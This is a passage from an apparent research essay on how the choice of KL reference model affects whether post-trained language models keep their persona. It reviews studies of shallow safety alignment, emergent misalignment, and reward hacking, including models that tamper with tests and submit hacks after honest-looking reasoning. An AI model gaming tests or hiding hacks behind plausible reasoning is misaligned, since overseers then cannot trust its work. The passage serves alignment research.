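These ceilings treat the assistant as a mixture of characters that stay constant through an answer. A post-trained model might instead keep giving substantial probability to returning to its usual voice, even partway through an answer in another one. If the chance of returning is 5% at each token, a policy that never returns diverges by another 0.05 nats per token, or about 25 nats over a 500-token answer. The ln(1/$w$) bound no longer limits the total, because it assumes that the character persists. At a β of 0.05, 25 nats lower the objective by 1.25, which is more than a 0/1 reward can add.

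Alternatively, the assistant reference may continue in whatever character the text already has. The policy then incurs the penalty in the opening and almost none afterwards, as it would with a base reference.

An older measurement favours the second possibility. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer. For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, they compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every token of those answers. The KL divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once an answer was already complying, the chat model predicted the next words much as the base model did. In terms of the identity, the bonus for each later token was close to zero, and nearly all the difference between the two references lay in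 how an answer begins.

The base models could already finish a refusal once it had been started for them. Making each base model's answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Post-training therefore had little to change beyond the opening.

Qi and colleagues explain why neither stage of post-training changes much beyond the opening of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write example answers don't begin helping with a harmful request and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the first half of a harmful answer, so the reward can't affect how it would continue.

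*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason, which is that training on the later tokens of a refusal barely changes the network. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each successive token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers to the same requests. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. Training on a token changes a network little if the network already gives that token a high probability. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the derivatives of its token probabilities with respect to its output scores have a squared size below 2ε.

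The theorem requires probabilities near 1. Lyu and colleagues describe values of about 0.5 as already high for ordinary language, and present their measurements as a softer version of the assumption. At 0.5 the bound equals 1, so it rules nothing out. The theorem is best read as describing the direction of the effect.

Refusing is only one trait, and Llama 2 and Gemma 7B are old, small models. But the penalty can behave the same way elsewhere. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an example in which a 4-billion-parameter model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, missing that the ice would melt. The researchers graded each token by the difference between its log-probability under that model and under a 235-billion-parameter model that answers the question correctly. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began a misleading phrase.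 The wrong answer at the end received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it. A single example proves little, but a persona could escape the penalty in the same way if its later words are highly probable under the reference given its earlier ones.

### Training that reaches deeper

Later work shows that the difference need not be shallow. Qi and colleagues deepened it by fine-tuning Llama 2's chat model on 256 examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The model then diverged much more from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. Its win rate against a fixed competitor on everyday requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

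Unusual examples may not be necessary. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to train three models whose built-in refusals other developers had removed. Their method moves from easy pairs to hard ones and replaces the reference between stages. Compared with standard DPO on the same data, it extended the effect beyond the first few tokens and lowered the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar tests by 13.6 percentage points.

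*SAVeR²* (2026) uses verifiable rewards to train reasoning models to work through safety questions. On safety data, the trained model's divergence from its starting model stayed high throughout the answer, while on general data it stayed very low. This suits a developer who wants to change only one kind of behaviour, but it complicates the argument about personas. Where the two models nearly agree, the bonus in the identity is nearly zero. On everyday prompts, then, a penalty toward the trained model would protect almost nothing that a penalty toward the starting model would not.

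A model can also represent something internally that doesn't show up in its predictions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and read the network's internal activity at that point. Signs that the text was harmful were far clearer there than at the words of the answer, and grew clearer as the harmful text got longer. But information that the network doesn't use to predict the next word adds nothing to the KL penalty.

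The result raises the possibility that a policy in another character incurs the opening penalty again in every turn of a conversation, because each reply starts with the same marker and the reference may favour its usual character most strongly just after it. At 3 nats a turn, ten turns would add up to 30 nats. But earlier replies in the new character are evidence that the next one will be too, so the reference may assign that character a higher probability in later turns. The size of the repeated penalty probably depends on how much multi-turn conversation the reference was trained on.

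A developer can also put a stronger penalty where the difference is. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models with a constraint toward the original model that was much tighter on the first five tokens than on the rest. They derive the constraint from a KL-penalised objective with a separate weight for each token position. When they taught Llama 2's chat model to summarise dialogues in the usual way, its rate of harmful answers to the test requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the constraint it rose only to 3.2%, and the quality score for the summaries was 50.1 instead of 51.7. Training on database queries gave a similar result, 15.4% against 3.2%. (Gemma's rate hardly moved on these tasks under either method.)

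This is the best support here for the fifth premise, since staying close to an assistant did preserve a trait the assistant had learned. But that trait appears in the first words of an answer, and the same kind of constraint would do much less to preserve honesty about a mistake on the third page.

### A distribution over assistants

The fourth premise also overstates how much post-training narrows a model. Under the persona selection model, the versions of the assistant that remain possible may all be polite, answer questions and decline to build weapons, yet differ in how readily they flatter, guess or admit ignorance.

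The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues gives some idea of how much variety remains. Their ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time after post-training. If that rate held on every question, a policy that always made such choices would have a divergence of 1.1 nats from the post-trained model, compared with 0.8 nats from the base model. Post-training would then have raised the penalty on consistent misalignment by about 0.3 nats, far less than the 9.2 nats in the example of the persona cut to one in a million. A commercial assistant, with heavier post-training, may well vary less on questions like these, but developers can't assume that it varies less on every trait, particularly traits nobody trained for.

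The bonus from an assistant reference also varies by trait. It is large for traits that post-training made much more common than they were in the base model. A good trait that the base model already showed just as often gets almost no bonus, because the ratio of the two models' probabilities is close to 1. For example, if patience with confused users came from pretraining and post-training didn't change it, both references protect it equally.

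### Faults that the reference also preserves

The KL penalty favors whatever earlier training made more likely, whether or not the developer wanted it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a fine-tuned reference encodes fluency, the habit of following instructions, and a prior over reasonable responses. That prior also includes the contractors' habits and the reward model's mistakes.

Stock phrasing is the easiest of these to quantify. Among the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested, Llama 2 opened its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. If those rates held on each request, a policy that never used the phrases would diverge by 3.2 nats from Llama 2 and 3.4 from Gemma. A developer who wanted warmer or more varied refusals would need a reward that outweighed a penalty of that size.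 If the reference were a base model that rarely uses such openings, the same change might incur almost no penalty.

The effect is different if the assistant flatters in only some answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a base model's answers flatter the user, and that post-training raises the share to 20% because raters like those answers. Removing flattery altogether then produces a divergence of only 0.2 nats from the assistant. Making every answer flattering produces a divergence of 1.6 nats from the assistant and 3.0 from the base model. With the assistant as the reference, a new reward can still remove the flattery, but there is a smaller penalty for spreading it. If the new reward slightly favours flattery, the base model is the safer reference on this trait.

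A reward model's mistakes can also count twice. If a developer trains an assistant on a reward, then runs a second stage with the same reward, the same β and the assistant as the new reference, the best policy is proportional to

$$\pi_B(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

which is what a single run from the base with half the penalty weight would aim for. In the Bayesian reading by Korbak and colleagues, the developer has presented the same evidence twice. A penalty that looks as strict as before is in effect half as strict about the flaws that both stages share.

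A reference can also keep a behaviour rare. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, ask which model should be the reference, a choice they say earlier work mostly took for granted. They focus on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one and tends to lose the larger model's rarer behaviours. If a developer distils first and then uses the small model as the reference for preference training, the policy seldom produces the lost behaviours, so it has few chances to be rewarded for them. When it does produce one, the penalty is large because the reference gives that behaviour so little probability.

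They tested this on a toy problem whose true distribution had eight clusters. One model covered six clusters, a distilled version covered three or four, and the reward favoured a single rare cluster. They ran PPO, DPO and another reinforcement learning method with 20 random seeds each, and training consistently ended up worse when the distilled model was the reference. With SmolLM2, a family of small language models, distilling before alignment also led to substantially lower reward and less of the target behaviour than aligning the larger model and then distilling it.

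Post-training can narrow a model much as distillation does, so the result plausibly carries over to personas. An assistant that has nearly lost a blunt, sceptical manner would be a poor reference for a developer who wants that manner back. But the two pipelines differ in their starting models as well as their references, and the first problem comes from the starting model. A policy that produces a behaviour once in a million answers will not learn it from a few hundred thousand samples, whatever the reference. The second problem is also milder than Cha and Cho's limiting argument implies, because they let the reference's probability go to zero, where the penalty becomes infinite. When the reference's probability is one in a million and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.69.

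### The assistant as a teacher

Developers have also used post-trained models as the source of the whole training signal. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates answers and a teacher model scores every token. The reward for a token is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student, so training only minimises the reverse KL from student to teacher. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, notes that code for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change to do this, because the teacher replaces the reference.

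The company tried it on the familiar problem of new training damaging old behaviour. The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, an open model that was already fully post-trained. They wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of documents and chat. Then they used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on a broad set of chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

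| Model | Questions about internal documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixed training had lost, and the model's knowledge of the documents improved slightly. The chat data in the mixture were the original model's own answers, which acts like a forward KL penalty, but no proportion of this data preserved the original score. Training only a small set of added parameters didn't preserve it either, and the model learned less about the documents.

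The log-probabilities of a post-trained model therefore contain enough information to rebuild much of its trained behaviour. In a separate experiment, the company trained a Qwen3 base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base. The copy matched its teacher in under ten update steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation was much faster because it gives feedback on every token rather than one reward at the end.

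Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) calls this arrangement the "earlier teacher" and says that GLM-5, an open language model, deals with the same kind of forgetting between stages of reinforcement learning. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a later paper, reports that the method's token-by-token estimate of the reverse KL is surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

The experiment is an easy test of the fifth premise. The best policy under a distillation objective is a copy of the teacher, since no reward pulls the other way, whereas a KL penalty has to hold a persona while something else rewards leaving it. Thinking Machines Lab mentions combining teacher grades with a task reward as future work, which would be the ordinary penalised objective with an assistant as the reference. The experiment also measured whether the model followed instructions, such as a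 required format. Many characters can do that equally well, so the result doesn't show whether the model kept its own.

The company also calls the reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the behaviour. That is correct, but the experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows why the behaviour may still be improbable for the people the teacher learned from. A teacher that flatters will also assign high probability to flattery.

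### A reference trained to have a character

*R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing a persona as the reference. Its persona, the Accountable Professional, asks for missing information but otherwise proceeds with the task, admits when a task is impossible, challenges false premises, and changes position in response to evidence but not pressure. Each principle therefore has two sides, such as asking when vital information is missing and answering when it isn't.

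Training had two stages. In the first, Qwen3-8B learned the character from written descriptions of its aims and principles and from complete worked examples. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for choosing the right course of action in mathematics, programming and factual questions, without any description of the character in the prompt. The second stage included a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.02, for diverging from the first-stage model. For comparison, the team ran the second stage alone on the original Qwen3-8B and also tested the original model with a description of the character in its prompt.

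| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | Character in the prompt | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers when it has enough information | 73.0% | 54.5% | 99.9% | 77.3% |
| Asks when information is missing | 71.0% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| Detects missing premises | 65.9% | 69.4% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Rejects harmless but suspicious-looking requests (lower is better) | 21.5% | 69.5% | 56.9% | 43.7% |

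The model trained with both stages beat the one trained with only the second in 10 of 12 tests. The most striking difference is in the first two rows, where the model with only the second stage always answered and never asked, while the character-trained model sometimes answered and sometimes asked.

The paper's figures suggest that the final policy's character did not come from the KL penalty toward its reference, the first-stage model. That model asked for missing information in only 46% of the cases that called for it, less often than the original Qwen3-8B. The second stage raised this to 85%, so the final policy moved well away from its reference on this trait, in the desired direction. If the reference's chance of asking were 46% on each prompt, the move would amount to 0.33 nats, and a weight of 0.02 would turn that into a penalty of less than 0.01.

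The collapse in the other run also incurred only a small penalty. That run presumably used the original Qwen3-8B as its reference, which asked 71% of the time. If so, giving up asking altogether would produce 1.2 nats of divergence and a penalty of about 0.025, again treating the average rate as the rate on each prompt. The real figures are higher if the reference was nearly certain to ask on some prompts. Still, at this weight neither reference could have done much to keep the proportion of asking to answering steady. The reward and the starting point probably explain more of the difference. Chance may also explain some of it, since the scores come without a spread across repeated runs.

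*R²A* shows that character training before reinforcement learning can help, but it doesn't show that the character-trained reference is the reason, because the two runs start from different models and are presumably also penalised toward different ones. Neither reference is a base model in the sense used here, because the original Qwen3-8B, which the paper calls a base model, is already an assistant.

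As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to compare a base reference with an assistant reference on measures of persona with everything else held the same. The calculations above suggest that, besides a common starting model, such an experiment would need a reward that favours some other persona by a known amount. It would also need values of β across the window where the predicted winner differs between the two references, since most of the weights in common use could fall outside it. Researchers would have to measure the persona both in the opening lines, where a shallow reference and a deep one look the same, and late in long answers.

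## Where the penalty is measured and what happens on other prompts

Such an experiment would also have to test the persona on prompts that training never used. The objective contains no term for prompts outside the training set, $D$, so two policies that answer every prompt in $D$ identically receive the same penalty, however much they differ on other prompts. Each half of the argument about personas rests on the assumption that a small measured divergence means an unchanged character, which is only true if the training prompts bring the character out.

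Suppose a base model gives a weight of 1% to a persona that writes the same code as its usual helpful programmer but insults people in conversation. Switching to this persona adds no divergence on coding prompts, because the code is identical, and at most 4.6 nats on conversational prompts. If one training prompt in 100 is conversational, the average divergence is at most 0.046 nats, and with a β of 0.05 the penalty is at most 0.0023. An assistant reference that gives the persona a weight of one in a million raises that maximum to only 0.0069.

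Nothing in this example pushes the model toward insults, because identical code earns identical rewards. The character changes only if the training signal favours answers that one character is more likely to give than another. Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case.

### The original experiment and its controls

In the insecure-code experiment mentioned earlier, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned chat models on coding requests paired with flawed answers. The models then gave toxic or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when Betley's team trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational.

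The educational version is the more informative control because the model still learned to write insecure code, but the code implied something different about its writer. A teacher who supplies a flawed example on request isn't malicious, so the examples give no reason to shift weight toward a malicious character. This fits the persona selection model well.

The size of the effect is in dispute. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the misaligned and well-behaved examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly move models back and forth between misaligned and well-behaved behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is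 Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when researchers rescore the same outputs with a different judge or threshold. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than absolute rates.

### A penalty on the harmful examples themselves

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty stops misalignment from spreading. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained assistant, on 5,400 subtly harmful answers per run, all from one of four areas: code, legal advice, medical advice or security advice. They added a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, equal to the KL divergence between the model and the original assistant multiplied by a weight λ. They computed this divergence only on the harmful examples, not on general conversation.

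To measure broad misalignment, the researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The researchers used held-out questions from the training area to measure how much of the narrow bad behaviour the model had learned. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions, followed by the percentage within the training area.

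| KL weight λ | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 19.6 / 16.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 13.8 / 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.1 / 3.5 |

At a weight of 0.1, which the team chose for its main comparison, the penalty cut broad misalignment by 88% to 92% and the narrow behaviour by 31% to 61%. Each figure comes from a single run, and another legal run at the same weight gave 2.2% and 8.7%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, showed a similar pattern. On legal advice, for instance, the penalty reduced broad misalignment from 40.8% to 5.8% and narrow misalignment from 31.3% to 7.7%.

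A penalty measured only on legal or medical questions did much to preserve the model's character in general conversation. This supports the fifth premise, since the reference was an assistant, but the objective doesn't explain the protection. Two models could give the same bad medical answers even if one was malicious everywhere and the other was normal outside medicine, and both would receive the same penalty. The protection must therefore come from how training changes a network that uses the same parameters for every prompt.

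One explanation is that the penalty acts like stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. In their medical runs, stopping early kept the model from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that broad misalignment usually grew as training loss fell. The code column above fits this explanation, because at a λ of 0.01 the model fully learned the narrow behaviour, yet broad misalignment fell by 73%. Legal advice fits less well, because the penalty removed most of the broad misalignment only at a weight that also removed most of the narrow behaviour.

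*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why training spreads the behaviour. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise it, general misalignment takes a smaller change to the network's parameters than misalignment in one area, and the general solution is also more stable. "Be malicious" is apparently simpler for a network to represent than "be malicious, but only about medicine". Zhang and colleagues give this some support. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and no schedule produced clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss.

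Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty suppresses the general solution, but that the misalignment spreads after very little further training without the penalty. A persona that survives a penalised run may therefore change in a short run without the penalty. This matters to developers who train in several stages and use a penalty in only some of them, or who let customers fine-tune the finished model.

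### What else the penalty blocked

A KL penalty discourages useful changes as well as bad ones. To show this, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the operators swap meanings. In its simplest version, plus means times and times means plus, so 4 + 2 is 8. The original model almost never answered such problems correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to between 30% and 38% on the three swapped versions, but fine-tuning with the penalty left it at 0% or 1%. On arithmetic with the usual meanings, the penalised model scored 48% and the unpenalised one 37%.

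The zeros are lower than the formula predicts. Suppose the original model gives the swapped answer a probability of one in a million, and the loss averages both of its terms over tokens in the same way. At a λ of 0.1, the loss is then lowest when the model being trained gives the swapped answer a probability of about 68%. Either training ended far from that point, or the code scaled the penalty differently from the formula. In both cases, the weight alone is a poor guide to how strict a penalty is in practice.

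The result was better on a more realistic task, learning Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in post-training data. The original model scored 0% on questions about Faroese texts. Fine-tuning raised this to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. Learning a language seems to conflict less with the assistant's existing habits than learning that plus means times. A change of persona could resemble either task, depending on how improbable the new voice is under the reference model.

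### Holding the character on other prompts

If the problem is that the penalty covers the wrong prompts, the obvious remedy is to measure it on ordinary conversation as well. Kaczér and colleagues did something close to this in one of their data-mixing runs. They had the original assistant answer general prompts from a public dataset, then mixed its answers into the harmful training data. Like the chat data in the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, these answers act as a forward KL penalty, here on prompts outside the harmful examples.

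To choose the added data in their best method, the team deliberately trained three misaligned models on the other areas, then selected ordinary question-and-answer pairs whose answers were much less likely under these models than under the aligned model. They left out refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent. The selected pairs are evidence about character. If the log-probability of a 100-token answer is 0.1 nats per token lower under a malicious model than under an aligned one, the answer shifts the odds toward the aligned one by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

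The next table uses the same two percentages as before. In both rows, the added data amounted to 5% of the harmful data, or about 270 examples.

| Added data | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant's answers | 0.8 / 54.1 | 2.5 / 23.4 | 4.5 / 54.0 | 1.6 / 17.3 |
| Selected answers | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Both methods removed most of the broad misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact, which the KL penalty on the harmful examples could not do. A few hundred examples of how the assistant talks were enough to preserve its character in conversation while it learned something different elsewhere. The selected answers also did not prevent the model from learning the swapped arithmetic.

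On the 32-billion-parameter model, however, the selected answers left more broad misalignment than the KL penalty in three of the four areas, and the team had to add 50% extra data to bring it below 0.5% in all four. The KL penalty also kept the models more coherent. When the smaller model was trained on insecure code without either method, 19.0% of its answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 13.1% with the selected answers and 0.6% with the penalty.

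Kaczér and colleagues tested two other defences that supply the bad character from outside during training. One adds a direction associated with evil behaviour to the model's internal activity, and the other adds the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant." If the malice is already present, training on the harmful examples is less likely to build it into the model. The educational framing used by Betley and colleagues worked in a similar way. The added direction reduced broad misalignment by 97% on average, but the prompt reduced it by only 32% to 52% in the smaller model.

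### How much the base model contributes

Fine-tuning that damages an assistant's character might bring back the base model's mixture of personas. If so, a penalty toward the base would be of little use, since the policy would be moving closer to its reference. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained Qwen models with the matching assistants after narrow fine-tuning, scoring the harmlessness of their answers question by question on 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harmful topics.

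The base model's score on a question was only weakly correlated with the misaligned model's score. The correlation averaged 0.30 on both sets, so the base model's score accounted for about 9% of the variation. The two models' average scores usually differed too. The network's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning was a better predictor, accounting for 20% to 50% of the variation whether the researchers took it from the base model or the assistant. What a model already represents about a question affects how it will later misbehave. But the misaligned model doesn't simply revert to the base model's behavior, and a developer can't tell from the base model's answers which character a narrow task will bring out.

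### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

So far this section has covered supervised fine-tuning, where the penalty compares two models on fixed answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the penalty applies to answers the policy wrote itself. Lambert adds that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction tuning does. If that is also true of unwanted traits, a change of character learned in reinforcement learning could spread further than one learned in supervised fine-tuning.

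Kaczér and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning test, on school mathematics with a model of 3 billion parameters. They used Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and rates each by how many standard deviations its reward lies from the group's average. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a β of 0.1. With a β of 1, it fell from 66% to 61%. The team did not measure misalignment in these runs, so the results show only how the penalty affects learning.

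The main evidence that reinforcement learning can change a model's character comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, such as by tampering with the tests that check a program. The team told models about such hacks, in the prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained them on real coding environments. Models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

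In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and varied the KL penalty. In one setting, the prompt described three possible hacks and asked the model not to use them. They trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to hack at most of these values. The Olmo runs started from models that had already had supervised fine-tuning, so if the reference was the starting model, as is usual, a penalty toward an assistant didn't stop those models from learning to hack.

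The relative weights of the penalty and the reward explain much of this. Even if the reference attempted a hack only once in a million answers, hacking every time would add a penalty of just 0.28 at a β of 0.02. Passing the tests earned up to 4 points of reward, before the algorithm rescaled it. The prompt also described the hacks, which must have made the reference much more likely to attempt them than that.

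Broad misalignment was much less consistent than hacking. Olmo 7B appears twice in Golechha and colleagues' list of their worst runs in this setting, with an average misalignment rate of 4.0% at a β of 0 and 4.3% at 0.02. In both runs it failed a test called Frame Colleague 18% of the time. For Olmo 32B, however, the larger penalty went with less misalignment but more unfaithful reasoning, in which the model worked through the problem honestly in its written thoughts and then submitted a hack. The researchers hypothesise that the hack had become a memorised routine and so had less effect on the rest of the model's behaviour.

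The penalty may also have encouraged the mismatch. The written reasoning is long, and the reference gives honest problem-solving high probability there, so changing it throughout could add a lot of divergence. The hack may take only a few lines. A policy can therefore keep its penalty low by sounding like the assistant for most of the answer and putting the hack at the end. If this happened, the penalty preserved the way the assistant writes but did not prevent the hack.

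### What the training code penalises

The calculations in earlier sections assume that training uses the exact objective. Training code only approximates it, and the details affect how strongly a change of persona is penalized. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the main implementation choices.

The code estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, usually with one of two formulas. Let $\alpha$ be the policy's probability for the token divided by the reference's. The k1 estimator is $\ln\alpha$, and the k3 estimator is $1/\alpha+\ln\alpha-1$, which is never negative. In the earlier example, where the policy uses slang half the time and the reference uses it 10% of the time, the two estimators give different values for each reply but the same average.

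| Sampled reply | α | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang | 5.00 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| Formal | 0.56 | −0.59 | 0.21 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Both averages equal the true divergence of 0.51 nats. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, or how the penalty changes as the parameters change, and that gradient depends on where the code puts the estimate. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss as a separate term for each token. The original GRPO adds k3 to the loss.

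If the code adds k1 to the loss and differentiates it, every sampled token receives the same push, regardless of its probability under the reference. These pushes cancel over many samples, so on average the penalty does nothing to hold the policy in place, even though the logs would show a sensible KL figure.

With k3 in the loss, each token's push is weighted by $1-1/\alpha$. Averaged over the policy's samples, this gives the gradient of the forward KL at that token, not the reverse KL. Suppose the choice of persona depends on one token with two options, and the policy picks the new persona half the time. Under the reverse KL, the pull back toward the reference is three times as strong when the reference gives the new persona a probability of one in a million as when it gives it 1%. With k3 in the loss, the two pulls differ by only 2%, so at that stage of training it would hardly matter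 whether the reference was a base model or an assistant.

Once the old persona has almost disappeared from the policy's outputs, the forward KL pulls the policy back toward it more strongly than the reverse KL does. But nearly all of that pull comes from the rare samples in which the old persona still appears, so a training run that never draws one gets almost none of the pull.

A penalty in the loss also ignores what a token leads to. Yao and colleagues prove that, for the reverse KL, the correct gradient gives the token at position $i$ the weight

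$$A_i-\beta\sum_{j\ge i}\ln\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})},$$

where $A_i$ is the part that comes from the reward. The sum runs from the token itself to the end of the answer, because an early token affects which later tokens the model will write. A penalty in the loss keeps only a local term for each token and drops the rest.

Suppose an answer can open in two ways, each with a probability of 50% under both the policy and the reference. After one opening, the policy produces flattery that adds 3 nats to the KL divergence. The full gradient discourages that opening because it counts the 3 nats that follow. The local version does not, because the opening is equally likely under both models. It acts only on the flattering words, once the policy has reached them. Ignoring later divergence matters more for a persona that enters through a neutral opening, or that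 the reference keeps predicting will end, than for one that shows in its first words, where most of the divergence arises anyway.

Putting the penalty in the reward restores the later terms in PPO, which credits each token with the rewards that come after it. In GRPO it causes a different problem, because GRPO standardises rewards within each group of answers. If every answer in a group passes the check, their rewards differ only in the KL penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the penalty weight β, so a tiny β has the same effect as a large one. Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed with this arrangement in all three models they tried.

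Standardising the reward also changes the penalty's relative strength. For a pass/fail check, Yao and colleagues show that GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the pass rate $p$. The slope of that function is 2 on a problem the policy passes half the time and 10 on one it passes 1% of the time. A penalty kept outside the standardised reward is therefore five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the harder problem. Hard problems are also where an unusual persona, such as the test-gamer, is most likely to be the only one that passes.

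Their own method standardises the reward first, then subtracts β times the sum of later log-ratios from each token's weight. They tested it on mathematics with three Qwen3 base models and measured the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. With the largest model, it beat putting k3 in the loss on all six benchmarks, including 64% against 51% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the policy drifted less. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it did worse on the same competition problems, with 41% against 47%. The runs measured solved problems and drift on mathematical prompts, so they don't show whether counting later divergence also keeps a model's character steady in conversation.

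## Moving, combined and absent references

The reference discussed so far is a single model that stays fixed throughout training. Many developers instead replace it with a newer copy of the policy from time to time, and others now train without a reference. Researchers have also worked out what happens when a developer penalises a policy for diverging from several models at once.

### A reference that follows the policy

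Replacing the reference repeats what happened when a developer trained an assistant twice on the same reward, which in effect halved the penalty weight. If each round uses a penalty weight of β and reaches its optimum before the developer replaces the reference, the policy after $N$ rounds is

$$\pi_N(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{N\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. A single run with the original reference and a penalty weight of β/$N$ would reach the same policy.

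For example, if a persona has a prior weight of one in 1,000, its answers all score 0.1 more than those of other personas, and β is 0.1, then each round multiplies its odds by $e$, or about 2.7. Ten rounds multiply them by about 22,000.

| Rounds completed | Persona's share of answers | KL from that round's reference, in nats | KL from the original reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
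| 5 | 13% | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.03 | 6.4 |

No round moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from its current reference, so the logged divergence would look harmless throughout. With a fixed reference, the persona's share would have stopped at 0.3%. A moving reference therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but not where it ends up. With a β of 1, the same change would take 100 rounds instead of ten.

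Developers usually replace the reference before the policy has converged, so a real run with $N$ references normally gets less far than β/$N$ suggests.

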